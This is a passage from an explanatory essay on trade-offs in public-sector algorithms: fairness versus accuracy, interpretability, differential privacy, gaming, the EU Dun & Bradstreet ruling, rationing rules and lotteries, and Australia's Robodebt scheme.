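Some of the optimal rules select people whose predicted chance of success is below a threshold instead of above it. Wilms and Heitz show this with an invented population and payoffs that could describe a treatment that saves sick patients but harms healthy ones. The hospital gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without any concern for fairness it would treat everyone whose probability of being sick is above a third. Treated patients gain 1 if they are sick and lose 1 if they are healthy. If the hospital wants the average benefit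 in the two groups to differ by less than 0.18, it keeps the most value for itself by treating the patients in the better-off group who are less likely to be sick and turning away those who are most likely to be. This narrows the gap because the patients turned away are the ones the treatment would be most likely to help.

Calling such a rule optimal means only that no other rule does better on the two numbers being compared. Before choosing a design from the frontier, a council should ask who gains and loses within each group. The proof also covers only one measure of fairness at a time, so it doesn't apply to a city that wants both equal false positive rates and equal detection rates.

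### What researchers have measured

Earlier studies reached different conclusions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), who argued that satisfying common definitions of fairness in criminal justice means having to "sacrifice some degree of public safety". It also cites Rodolfa and colleagues (2021), who reported negligible trade-offs in machine learning for public policy.

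Newer results show that fairness constraints can reduce accuracy or slightly improve it, sometimes on the same data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports how accuracy changed under fairness constraints in five evaluations. In one, FairGround, the constraints removed 96% to 97% of the gap in selection rates for each of three common types of model. Two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the third lost only one. On data about students, two models each lost 7.6 points, and the gap widened for one of them. On COMPAS data, no model lost more than 3.5 points, and one became slightly more accurate, which is possible because the unconstrained model needn't have been the best available. These figures also reflect a change in what the models were deciding, so the constraints may not account for all of the loss.

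Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found much larger losses on COMPAS data. When they made a model rate Black and other defendants high-risk at nearly the same rate, its accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black defendants and 4.51% for the others. They measured accuracy against the dataset's outcome variable, which seems to be the COMPAS risk score itself. If so, the loss mostly reflects disagreement with COMPAS, which is expected when trying to correct it.

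In a two-year follow-up of rearrests, the constrained model made 252 mistakes about Black defendants, compared with 170 for the unconstrained model, and 172 about other defendants, compared with 151. The constraint nearly eliminated one kind of mistake but greatly increased the other. It therefore made predictions of rearrest less accurate overall, and the disagreement is about whether that matters.

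In a mortgage example from a 2023 paper by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, a fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4% to 1.46%. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by about 6%. Overall accuracy fell by 3%, and the false positive rate rose by 362%. But the data recorded which applications lenders had approved, not who later repaid. A false positive here is an application that the model approved but the lender had refused, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have defaulted.

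### Why property taxes are different

In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied property tax assessment, where accuracy and fairness usually improve together. US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. The team compared these estimates with the prices of 26 million homes sold in about 95% of counties between 2018 and 2023. In 98% of counties, owners of cheaper homes were taxed on a larger share of their home's value than owners of expensive ones.

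When property tax takes a larger share of a cheaper home's value, the main reason is poor information. Suppose an assessor knows almost nothing about two homes, worth $100,000 and $300,000, and values both at $200,000. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.67% of the more expensive one's. If the assessor learns the homes' sizes and changes the estimates to $130,000 and $270,000, the owners pay 1.3% and 0.9%. The better information makes the estimates more accurate and the tax fairer.

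Smith and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared a model that used three facts about each property with one that used up to twelve more. Among 2,059 counties, 908 had statistically significant changes in both accuracy and fairness, and both improved in 907 of them. They then added public census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. The results support the claim that when better data change both accuracy and fairness, they usually improve both. They are less informative about how often better data have that effect, since fewer than half the counties in each experiment showed significant changes in both measures.

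Even in property tax, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness. Owners can appeal against a valuation that is too high. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County, Illinois, appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct mistakes and still make the tax less fair, because they mostly reduce the bills of people with expensive homes.

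The property results differ from the COMPAS results partly because the property researchers added information, while the COMPAS researchers restricted how a model could use the information it had. Many assessors could also have done much better with the data they had. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already do nearly as well as their data allow.

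Whether accuracy and fairness conflict also depends on how fairness is defined. A perfectly accurate valuation produces a perfectly proportional tax, and a perfect predictor has equal error rates across groups. But when base rates differ, a perfect predictor doesn't select each group at the same rate. Even if the city could identify every error, flagging 30% of each group would mean 100 mistakes and limit its accuracy to 90%. Better data can therefore help a city that wants equal error rates, but it won't remove the conflict if the city wants equal selection rates.

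### From a trade-off in a model to a conflict of values

Fazelpour argues, for reasons of validity, composition and dynamics, that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a conflict between the corresponding values. On this view, a less accurate model need not lead to less accurate decisions, though people often assume that it must.

A measure is valid if it measures what people care about. Suppose officials have searched A's files less thoroughly, and the city flags another 50 applications in A. The records show errors in 15 of them and none in the other 35, so measured accuracy falls by two points. If 25 of those 35 contain errors that officials overlooked, the city has found 40 errors and wrongly held 10 payments, and its true accuracy has risen by three points. The health-care software that predicted costs instead of illness had a similar fault. Fazelpour suggests treating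 a measured trade-off as a reason to examine the label before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

Composition matters because a model is often only one part of a decision. Imagine that one version of the city's system makes 240 mistakes, of which officials catch 20, and another makes 250, of which they catch 60 because its mistakes are easier to recognise. The less accurate version leaves 190 mistakes uncaught, compared with 220 for the other. The same can happen with fairness, because officials may cancel out a model's bias or add to it. Fazelpour cites research showing that a system can be unfair even when its components are fair, and that a fair system can have components that look unfair on their own.

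The trade-off between accuracy and fairness can change once people start using a system. Research on workplaces suggests that greater diversity can hurt performance in a very uniform team but improve it in one that is already somewhat mixed, so a short-term loss may bring a lasting gain. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) argues that some trade-offs appear because researchers test decisions on an unchanging population, and that they might not persist after deployment. Fairness can also worsen over time. If a bank equalises approval rates between groups by lending to people who can't repay, they default, their credit scores fall, and the gap between the groups can grow.

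Fazelpour claims only that giving up some accuracy in a model can serve both accuracy and fairness in the decisions, not that it always does. In the bank example, it serves neither for long. Fazelpour also accepts that real conflicts between values remain and that a wider view reveals new ones. For example, letting more people help design a system can improve it but can also cause delays. The argument is most useful against precise claims about value drawn from a model alone. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that algorithms make it possible to "precisely quantify trade-offs among society's different goals". A curve showing how many errors the city misses at each false positive rate describes the model precisely, but not what officials do with the flags.

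### Whether the cost is real

Cofone goes further and calls the general trade-off a myth, arguing that the stand-in a model predicts is often biased in the way that a fairness constraint corrects. COMPAS, for example, uses arrest as a stand-in for crime. Some criminologists Cofone cites estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, while others put the gap at 9% to 22%. If arrests exaggerate the difference between the groups, a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crime better. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

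Cofone accepts that there can be a real trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but only if the definition of fairness does not already include accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks what people care about, and that outcome is not biased.

The first condition is mistaken as Cofone applies it. Equal error rates can be equally high, so pursuing them can reduce accuracy. Cofone says it cannot, because equal error rates include accuracy. The city equalised its false positive rates and lost accuracy, even though its detection rates, which had been equal, moved apart. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's study also suggests this, since they got equivalent results when they repeated their COMPAS test with equal error rates as the constraint.

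The argument about biased outcomes is much stronger, but it shows only that the measured loss of accuracy may be wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, so nobody can check whether the constrained model predicts crime better. Equal selection rates would be the right correction only if the groups' true rates of offending were about equal. Cofone concedes that a constraint could correct too much or too little. Either is possible, since estimates of the bias in arrests range from 9% to more than double.

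The argument that fairness reduces accuracy is strongest where the recorded outcomes are sound and the system is already close to the best achievable combination of the two. Cofone gives the example of a medical test based on reliable biological markers. If the disease is more common in one group and a hospital must flag equal shares of both, it will miss sick patients, many of them in the group with more disease. The constraint may therefore harm the people it was meant to help. In 2018 the legal scholar Sandra Mayson similarly argued that equalising error rates in criminal justice might increase the total burden of prediction on communities of colour.

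The city can find out which case it faces more easily than a court can, because it can recheck old files, whereas a court can't observe unreported crimes. A recheck might show that errors were as common in A as in B and that much of the apparent loss of accuracy came from careless records. If it confirmed that errors were twice as common in B, the stricter threshold would be letting through 60 real overpayments, and the city would have to decide whether it was worth missing them to spare 50 people a wrongful delay.

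## Transparency, privacy and security against accuracy and fairness

Whichever threshold the city chooses, the cleaner may want to know why the payment stopped, and may also want the city to keep a file of wages and debts private. The city wants to stop dishonest applicants from learning how to get past the screening. These aims can conflict with one another, and meeting any of them can make the system less accurate or less fair.

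### Three meanings of transparency

People want transparency for different reasons and use the word to mean three different things. One is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a points system that adds two points for irregular hours and one for an old debt. This mainly serves reliability, because officials can see what the score leaves out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS scores ignore the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for seriousness themselves, but many may not know that the scores omit it.

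When a model is too complex to follow, engineers can use a post-hoc explanation to account for its output after the fact. SHAP, a popular method, estimates how much each input raised or lowered a particular score. These estimates can help the person affected spot a wrong entry or decide whether to appeal. But Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that such explanations are approximations and may not reflect how the model reached its output.

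Disclosure means telling people that the system exists, what it is for and what rules govern its use. It serves accountability because councillors and journalists can't question a system they have never heard of. Disclosure doesn't depend on how easy the system is to understand, since a city can disclose a great deal about a model that nobody can follow or keep a three-line rule secret.

Fazelpour observes that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake, so the city should first ask what interpretability is for. If the aim is to let the cleaner correct a mistake, a copy of the facts on file might help more than a simpler model.

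### Are simple models less accurate?

Requiring a model to be interpretable limits the choice of models, just as a fairness requirement does. This limit may reduce accuracy a lot or not at all, although many engineers believe that a model has to be complex to be accurate.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are easy to interpret, such as age or number of past crimes. Rudin says simple methods often do about as well as complex ones on such data, if it is well prepared. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by understanding the results, which helped it correct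 the data and try again.

Complex models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries, roughly the number COMPAS requires, has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error. For a form with two entries, the chance is about 2%.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim on two public-policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese pupils likely to fail their final year, so that schools could offer tutoring. The other was to identify homes in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. In both cases the researchers assumed that staff could deal with only a quarter of the pupils or homes. The table gives the best result for each kind of model.

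| | Complex models | Interpretable models |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Pupils: precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Homes: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Homes: precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The complex models are barely more accurate than the interpretable ones. But if assessors visited 1,000 homes, 850 would be the right ones using the complex model and 780 using the interpretable model. An agency that can check only a few cases should therefore compare models on the cases it would check.

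The team also asked people who worked in schools and property, 168 in each study, to predict what a model would do with a particular pupil or home. On average they did no better with interpretable models than with complex ones, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the factor at the top mattered most, even when it didn't. So a model that engineers call interpretable may still confuse the people who use it. These results are weaker evidence that complex models are transparent, because everyone was given a ranking of the model's factors, and predicting an output is easier than finding out why a decision was wrong.

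Newer comparisons mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven common machine-learning models with seven additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input so that people can inspect each effect. It found no strict trade-off across 20 datasets. A new kind of network, trained in advance to make predictions from tables it has never seen, complicates this finding. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports that the best of these networks averaged 87.2% accuracy on 69 datasets. CatBoost, an established complex method, reached 84.9%, an additive model 84.0%, and logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, 76.4%. No model had more than 1,600 rows to learn from, so the gaps might differ for an agency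 with millions of records.

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method reached 85.6%. A pre-trained network picks out similar past cases, and a weighted sum fitted partly to those cases makes the prediction. Anyone can check the sum, but the sum doesn't show why the network picked those cases, so the method is only partly interpretable.

Whether to use a model at all may also matter more than a small loss of accuracy. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) predicted which Danish students would finish their degrees. Ranking applicants by average grade and study programme gave an AUC of at most 0.646. Logistic regression, a simple model, provided most of the gain, reaching 0.685 with more detailed grades. A transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, reached 0.696.

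The claim that simple models are less accurate is most convincing for images, where a single pixel means little and where Rudin accepts that complex networks predict much better. It can also hold for tables, as with the King County homes, especially if the simple model is very crude. Agarwal, a computer scientist, proves that every classifier that is simple in a certain formal sense can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. For example, a points system might treat everyone with irregular hours alike, while a more complex rule could let through those whose payslips match the form. The proof shows that a better rule exists, but engineers may not find it, and officials may not notice if the engineers get it wrong.

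### Whether an explanation can replace a simple model

If complex models do predict better, the city could use one and explain its outputs afterwards. Rudin objects that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the cleaner can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

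A model built to explain another could match all its outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose the original model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. The second model could imitate it using race, and a defendant would then read that race was the reason for the score. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores. The objection doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which doesn't depend on knowing how COMPAS works.

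### Differential privacy and small groups

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that any result would be nearly as likely if one person's record were different or missing. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ.

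A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero, the cleaner's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and about 148 when ε is 5, a value researchers often use.

This protects the cleaner from someone who studies the finished model to find out whose files were used to build it. It doesn't stop the city from counting the cleaner's old debts, which the cleaner may mind more. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* argues for definitions that fit the setting, and a suitable definition here would have to cover both concerns.

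Noise distorts statistics about small groups the most. Suppose the city publishes how many applications in each group contain an error. One person can change a count by at most one, so every group's count needs the same amount of noise. With ε at 0.1, a standard method adds or subtracts 10 on average. In group A, reporting 110 errors instead of 100 raises the reported error rate from 20% to 22%. In a group of 25 applicants with five errors, reporting 15 raises it from 20% to 60%.

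Something similar happens when engineers train a model to protect privacy. At each small step of training, every record in a random batch shifts the model's settings in some direction. The usual private method limits the size of each shift and adds noise to the total. Records of an unfamiliar kind tend to cause the largest shifts, so the limit reduces their influence most, and there are too few of them to outweigh the noise.

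In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. An ordinary model then recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos, while a private model recognised 77% of eights and 98% of twos. Limiting each example's pull on the model without adding noise gave 93% for eights, so most of the lost accuracy came from combining the limits with the noise. They also found that a private model that guessed people's gender from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images.

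Demelius, Kowald and colleagues later found, in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), that private training widened gaps between groups on some datasets and measures but not on others. Adjusting the training settings sometimes helped, but each round of adjustment leaks more information. They also cite evidence that a large group with more complex data can lose more than a small one.

Privacy can reduce accuracy very little or a great deal, even on the same data. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI (2026)* reproduces results from Pannekoek and Spigler, who predicted incomes from US census data with the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1. A neural network's accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 84.0%, but logistic regression's fell from 83.8% to 62.6% and varied widely between runs. When they made the network both private and fair, its accuracy was 83.0%, and the gap between groups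 in the share of people predicted to have high incomes fell from 13.1 to 4.8 percentage points.

More data also help. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness? (2026)* cites a proof by Mangold and colleagues that the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. This is of little help to a group that will always be small. The same paper cites evidence that attackers can more easily tell whether members of minority groups were in the training data, so the people most harmed by the noise may also have the greatest need for the privacy it provides.

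Agencies sometimes share synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, to avoid releasing people's files. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation (2026)* reports that modelling each group separately generally makes such data fairer. But under strong differential privacy, separate modelling put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups differed in size, because there was less information about the minority to offset the noise that differential privacy adds.

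### Testing for bias without knowing people's groups

The city had to know which group each person belonged to to discover that the system's false positive rate was 10% in group A and 26.7% in group B. If the groups are ethnic or religious, this information is among the data that privacy laws protect most strictly. Deleting it would prevent the city from measuring the gap, and wouldn't make the system fair.

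One way round the problem is to estimate group membership. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race on consumer loans other than mortgages, so analysts often infer it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose the city did this and was right about 80% of the people in each group, and its mistakes were unrelated to who was flagged. Among error-free applicants, it would put 380 people in A, of whom 48 were flagged, and 320 in B, of whom 72 were flagged. The false positive rates would appear to be 12.6% and 22.5%, a gap of about 10 percentage points, when the true gap is nearly 17. Guessing people's ethnicity from their names may also offend them, even if the purpose is to protect them.

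A trusted third party can also hold the sensitive data and run the tests. Nielsen and colleagues worked with records held by Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. Their main models used only grades and enrolment details, but the office's records let them compare accuracy by sex, origin and family background. This works less well for small groups. When the team compared academic fields, it left out applicants whom people had assessed individually, because there were too few of them and their privacy was at risk.

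Lawmakers can also create exceptions. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, subject to safeguards. Even with such an exception, if the city has never recorded ethnicity, it must still ask applicants for it, and those who fear discrimination have good reason not to answer.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Public agencies often buy prediction software, and vendors have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Rudin points out that a company charging for each prediction could lose its income if customers had a simple published rule to use instead. A firm that has spent years collecting good data has a reasonable claim to protection. That claim is much weaker when a three-rule model is just as accurate as the firm's software, because the public then gives up scrutiny without getting better predictions.

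Disclosure can also help people game a system by changing their answers to get a better score without changing what the score is meant to measure. If the city announced that irregular hours lead to checks, some applicants would report the same hours every week. In Denmark, Nielsen and colleagues got their best predictions by including which courses students had applied for and in what order. Applicants who knew this could list courses to get a better score. However, the inputs they could manipulate added little, since no model's AUC exceeded 0.705.

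How much secrecy the city needs depends on which inputs people can fake. If it announces that it compares forms with tax records, honest applicants will check their figures and dishonest ones will gain little. The city could therefore publish the system's purpose, inputs and error rates, and show the exact thresholds only to auditors. But if the system stops working once people understand it, the city should probably look for inputs that are harder to fake.

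### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on how much a company must reveal about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. Yet the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)*, a post on a consumer-law blog. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court handling enforcement then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

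According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. For example, the cleaner might learn from a letter that the score would have been 0.15 instead of 0.35 if the hours had been the same every week.

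A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves trade secrets. The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen identifies the provision at issue as section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act.

Sending secrets to a judge or regulator is a sensible compromise, though it takes time that someone who needs a phone contract may not have. Applicants can still game the system under the ruling, since a dishonest one can learn from a letter about irregular hours what to write next time. The ruling may also favour interpretable models. If a company must describe the principles it actually applied, an explanation that only imitates the model's outputs might not be enough.

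### Security and the other protections

Gaming by individual applicants is a mild form of a wider security problem. In an evasion attack, someone alters the inputs to force a particular decision, such as loan approval. In a poisoning attack, someone plants false records in the training data. Engineers can defend against both, but the defences have side effects. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on these side effects as background to a survey about which ones people would accept. The table lists some of the main conflicts, with an example of how each might arise in the city's screening.

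| Protection | What it can weaken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, through added noise | Accuracy; fairness to small groups | The noise hides a pattern found in only a few files |
| Security against manipulation | Accuracy; privacy | A model trained to give steady answers around each past file reveals more about those files |
| Fairness between groups | Accuracy; privacy; security | A model fitted closely to a small group reveals whose files it learned from |

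The table shows possible side effects but not their size. The census results suggest that the size can depend heavily on the model, so the city would need to retest accuracy, group error rates and privacy each time it added a protection.

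## Efficiency and scarce resources against need and individual attention

Retesting takes staff time, and saving staff time is often the main reason for buying an automated system. Supporters claim that these systems reduce the staff time each decision takes and direct scarce help or attention to where it does the most good. If an official needs 12 minutes to read a file, reading all 1,000 applications takes 200 hours, while reading only the 300 that the system flags takes 60. In those 60 hours, the official finds about twice as many errors as in 300 files picked at random.

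The claim about targeting is strongest in child protection. According to *Better Together?*, when investigators confirm for the first time that a child has been maltreated, in most cases the child was already the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. An office that ranked its reports better might reach some of these children sooner without hiring more staff.

Each kind of efficiency can crowd out a social value. Cheaper decisions usually mean less individual attention, and the cleaner can explain the irregular hours only to someone who has time to listen. Better targeting can direct help away from the person who needs it most. When the city's adviser had time for one call, calling the cleaner prevented more errors, even though the other applicant was more likely to make a mistake. A council with a good ranking may also fail to ask why it has so few places to offer.

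### Strict ranking and weighted shares

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two rules for rationing public help. Strict ranking serves the group with the highest priority first, then the next, until the places run out. Everyone in the group where they run out has an equal chance. Weighted shares reserve a fixed portion of the places for each group. If B is the number of places, n the size of a group and w its share of the total weight, each member's chance is

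w × B / n, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose 100 people need housing. They fall into three groups of 20, 30 and 50 people, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Chance of a place | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 40 places | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Strict ranking, 10 places | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted shares, 40 places | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Weighted shares, 10 places | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

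With weighted shares, cutting the number of places from 40 to 10 lowers everyone's chances in the same proportion, so people in the first group remain 2.5 times as likely to get a place as people in the second. Under strict ranking, people in the first group are 1.5 times as likely to get a place before the cut, and people in the second group have no chance after it.

Scarcity can also widen relative gaps between people who differ in ways the ranking doesn't use, such as where they live. Suppose 40 of the 100 live in the north of the city, with 12 in the first group, 12 in the second and 16 in the third. The other 60 live in the south, with 8, 18 and 34. Strict ranking houses 50% of the northerners and 33% of the southerners when there are 40 places, but 15% and 7% when there are 10. The gap falls from 17 percentage points to 8, but northerners go from being 1.5 times as likely as southerners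 to get a place to being 2.25 times as likely. With weighted shares, they are 1.4 times as likely in both cases.

Moon and Guha suggest that officials may find a small difference in percentage points acceptable, while people waiting for housing are more likely to notice the ratio. They illustrate this with data on Toronto's shelters. If families come before single adults and only 5% of people get housing, about 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get it. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees have a 26% better chance. Giving families a weight of 70 and single adults a weight of 30 would halve that advantage to 13%. The ratio can also mislead, since southerners in the invented city lose far more from the missing 30 places than from the ranking.

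The ratios also don't show how many of the people with the highest priority go without a place under weighted shares. With 10 places, five go to people outside the first group, while 15 of the 20 people in it get nothing. That is hard to defend if those 20 might die outdoors. Fixed weights also respond badly when urgent need grows. If ten more people join the first group when there are 40 places, strict ranking still houses all 30 of them and cuts the second group's chance to 0.33. Fixed weights leave the second group's chance at 0.4 and cut the first group's to 0.67. More generally, *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows that, compared with simply maximising benefit, the loss of benefit has no upper limit under some fairness rules but is limited under a version of proportional fairness.

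The model covers a single round of decisions, assumes nobody discriminates within a group, and doesn't measure how much a place would help each person. It also leaves places empty when a group's share exceeds its size. With 60 places, the weights would reserve 30 for the 20 people in the first group, and a real office would presumably give the spare ten to someone else. Moon and Guha object to treating efficient targeting as a reason to cut budgets and "do more with less", because the same ranking can produce much larger relative gaps when there are fewer places, though they don't reject prioritising itself.

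### Lotteries near the cut-off

When an office serves people strictly in order of group, the last group served faces a small lottery, since everyone in it has the same chance. A risk score can remove that lottery because almost any two people's scores differ at some decimal place. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that offices should often reintroduce some randomness.

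The philosopher John Broome thinks of fairness in terms of claims, meaning what people are owed. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one would have a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other a 49% chance. Always choosing the patient with the better chance ignores the other's claim, which is nearly as strong. Broome would hold a lottery that gives everyone with a claim some chance, and gives better odds to people with stronger claims.

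Their other argument for partial lotteries is that scores are uncertain. If many employers use the same software, one mistake about an applicant can lead all of them to reject that person. In one set of simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered the expected benefit by about 2%, but the share of people rejected by every decision-maker fell by more than 20%.

A lottery can send help to people who need it less. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines one patient who would die without a medicine and another who would lose a finger. If the second patient won the draw, the result would seem very unfair. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, in which the people with the strongest claims get half the places outright and people near the cut-off enter a weighted draw for the rest.

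They tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, imagining an office that could help a quarter of the people in the data. Of everyone in the data, 44% stayed out of work for at least a year. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63% did. Choosing people by partial lottery instead lowered that figure by only 0.8%.

The lottery lost little because the model's scores barely distinguished between people near the cut-off. In such cases, an office that insists on the exact ranking is claiming to know more about need than it does. The objection to a lottery is much stronger where scores separate people well. The test counted everyone who was out of work for a year as equally in need, so it could not show whether the lottery passed over people with no savings in favour of people with plenty.

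Instead of holding a lottery, an office might hope to spread chances by choosing among equally accurate models. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified people. In their health-care case study, however, the models they sampled missed many less discriminatory selections, partly because all the good models rated some qualified people as risky. A lottery can reach people whom every model ranks low, if the office lets them enter.

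Jain, Creel and Wilson would not use lotteries for every decision. A criminal court should judge each defendant on the facts of the case, because acquittals are not a scarce resource.

### Robodebt and the cost of cheap decisions

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to make decisions cheaper. It looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the reported figure was right or repay the difference in benefit.

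Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 of income to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and can create a debt where there was no overpayment. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports Professor Whiteford's finding that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income.

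For years before Robodebt, officials had compared tax and benefit records to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to review. The officer would contact the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years to review at that rate. The government could pursue them all only by giving up most of the individual attention. But officers had already been choosing the files with the largest discrepancies, so they had probably found most of the money.

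*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces part of the official inquiry's report, describes how the work shifted to recipients, who had to account for earnings from as far back as five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40% of people made contact during the pilots, but the department then treated silence as grounds for a debt based on averaged income, and added a 10% penalty to debts. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

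The scheme unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people, or roughly A$3,300 each, according to the prime minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* says the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through the scheme, which was meant to save A$4.7 billion. The royal commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

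In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing that proposal and the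 other by misleading the Ombudsman.

Robodebt looked efficient to a department that counted only its own costs. Under the older process, an officer used much the same records but had to find out what a discrepancy meant. Robodebt saved officers that time by making recipients search for payslips, and those who found none could end up paying money they did not owe. The scheme also involved illegality and deception, so it doesn't show that every automated check will harm people in this way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including more face-to-face help and more social workers, which would use some of the money that automation saves.

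### Caseworkers who set the scores aside

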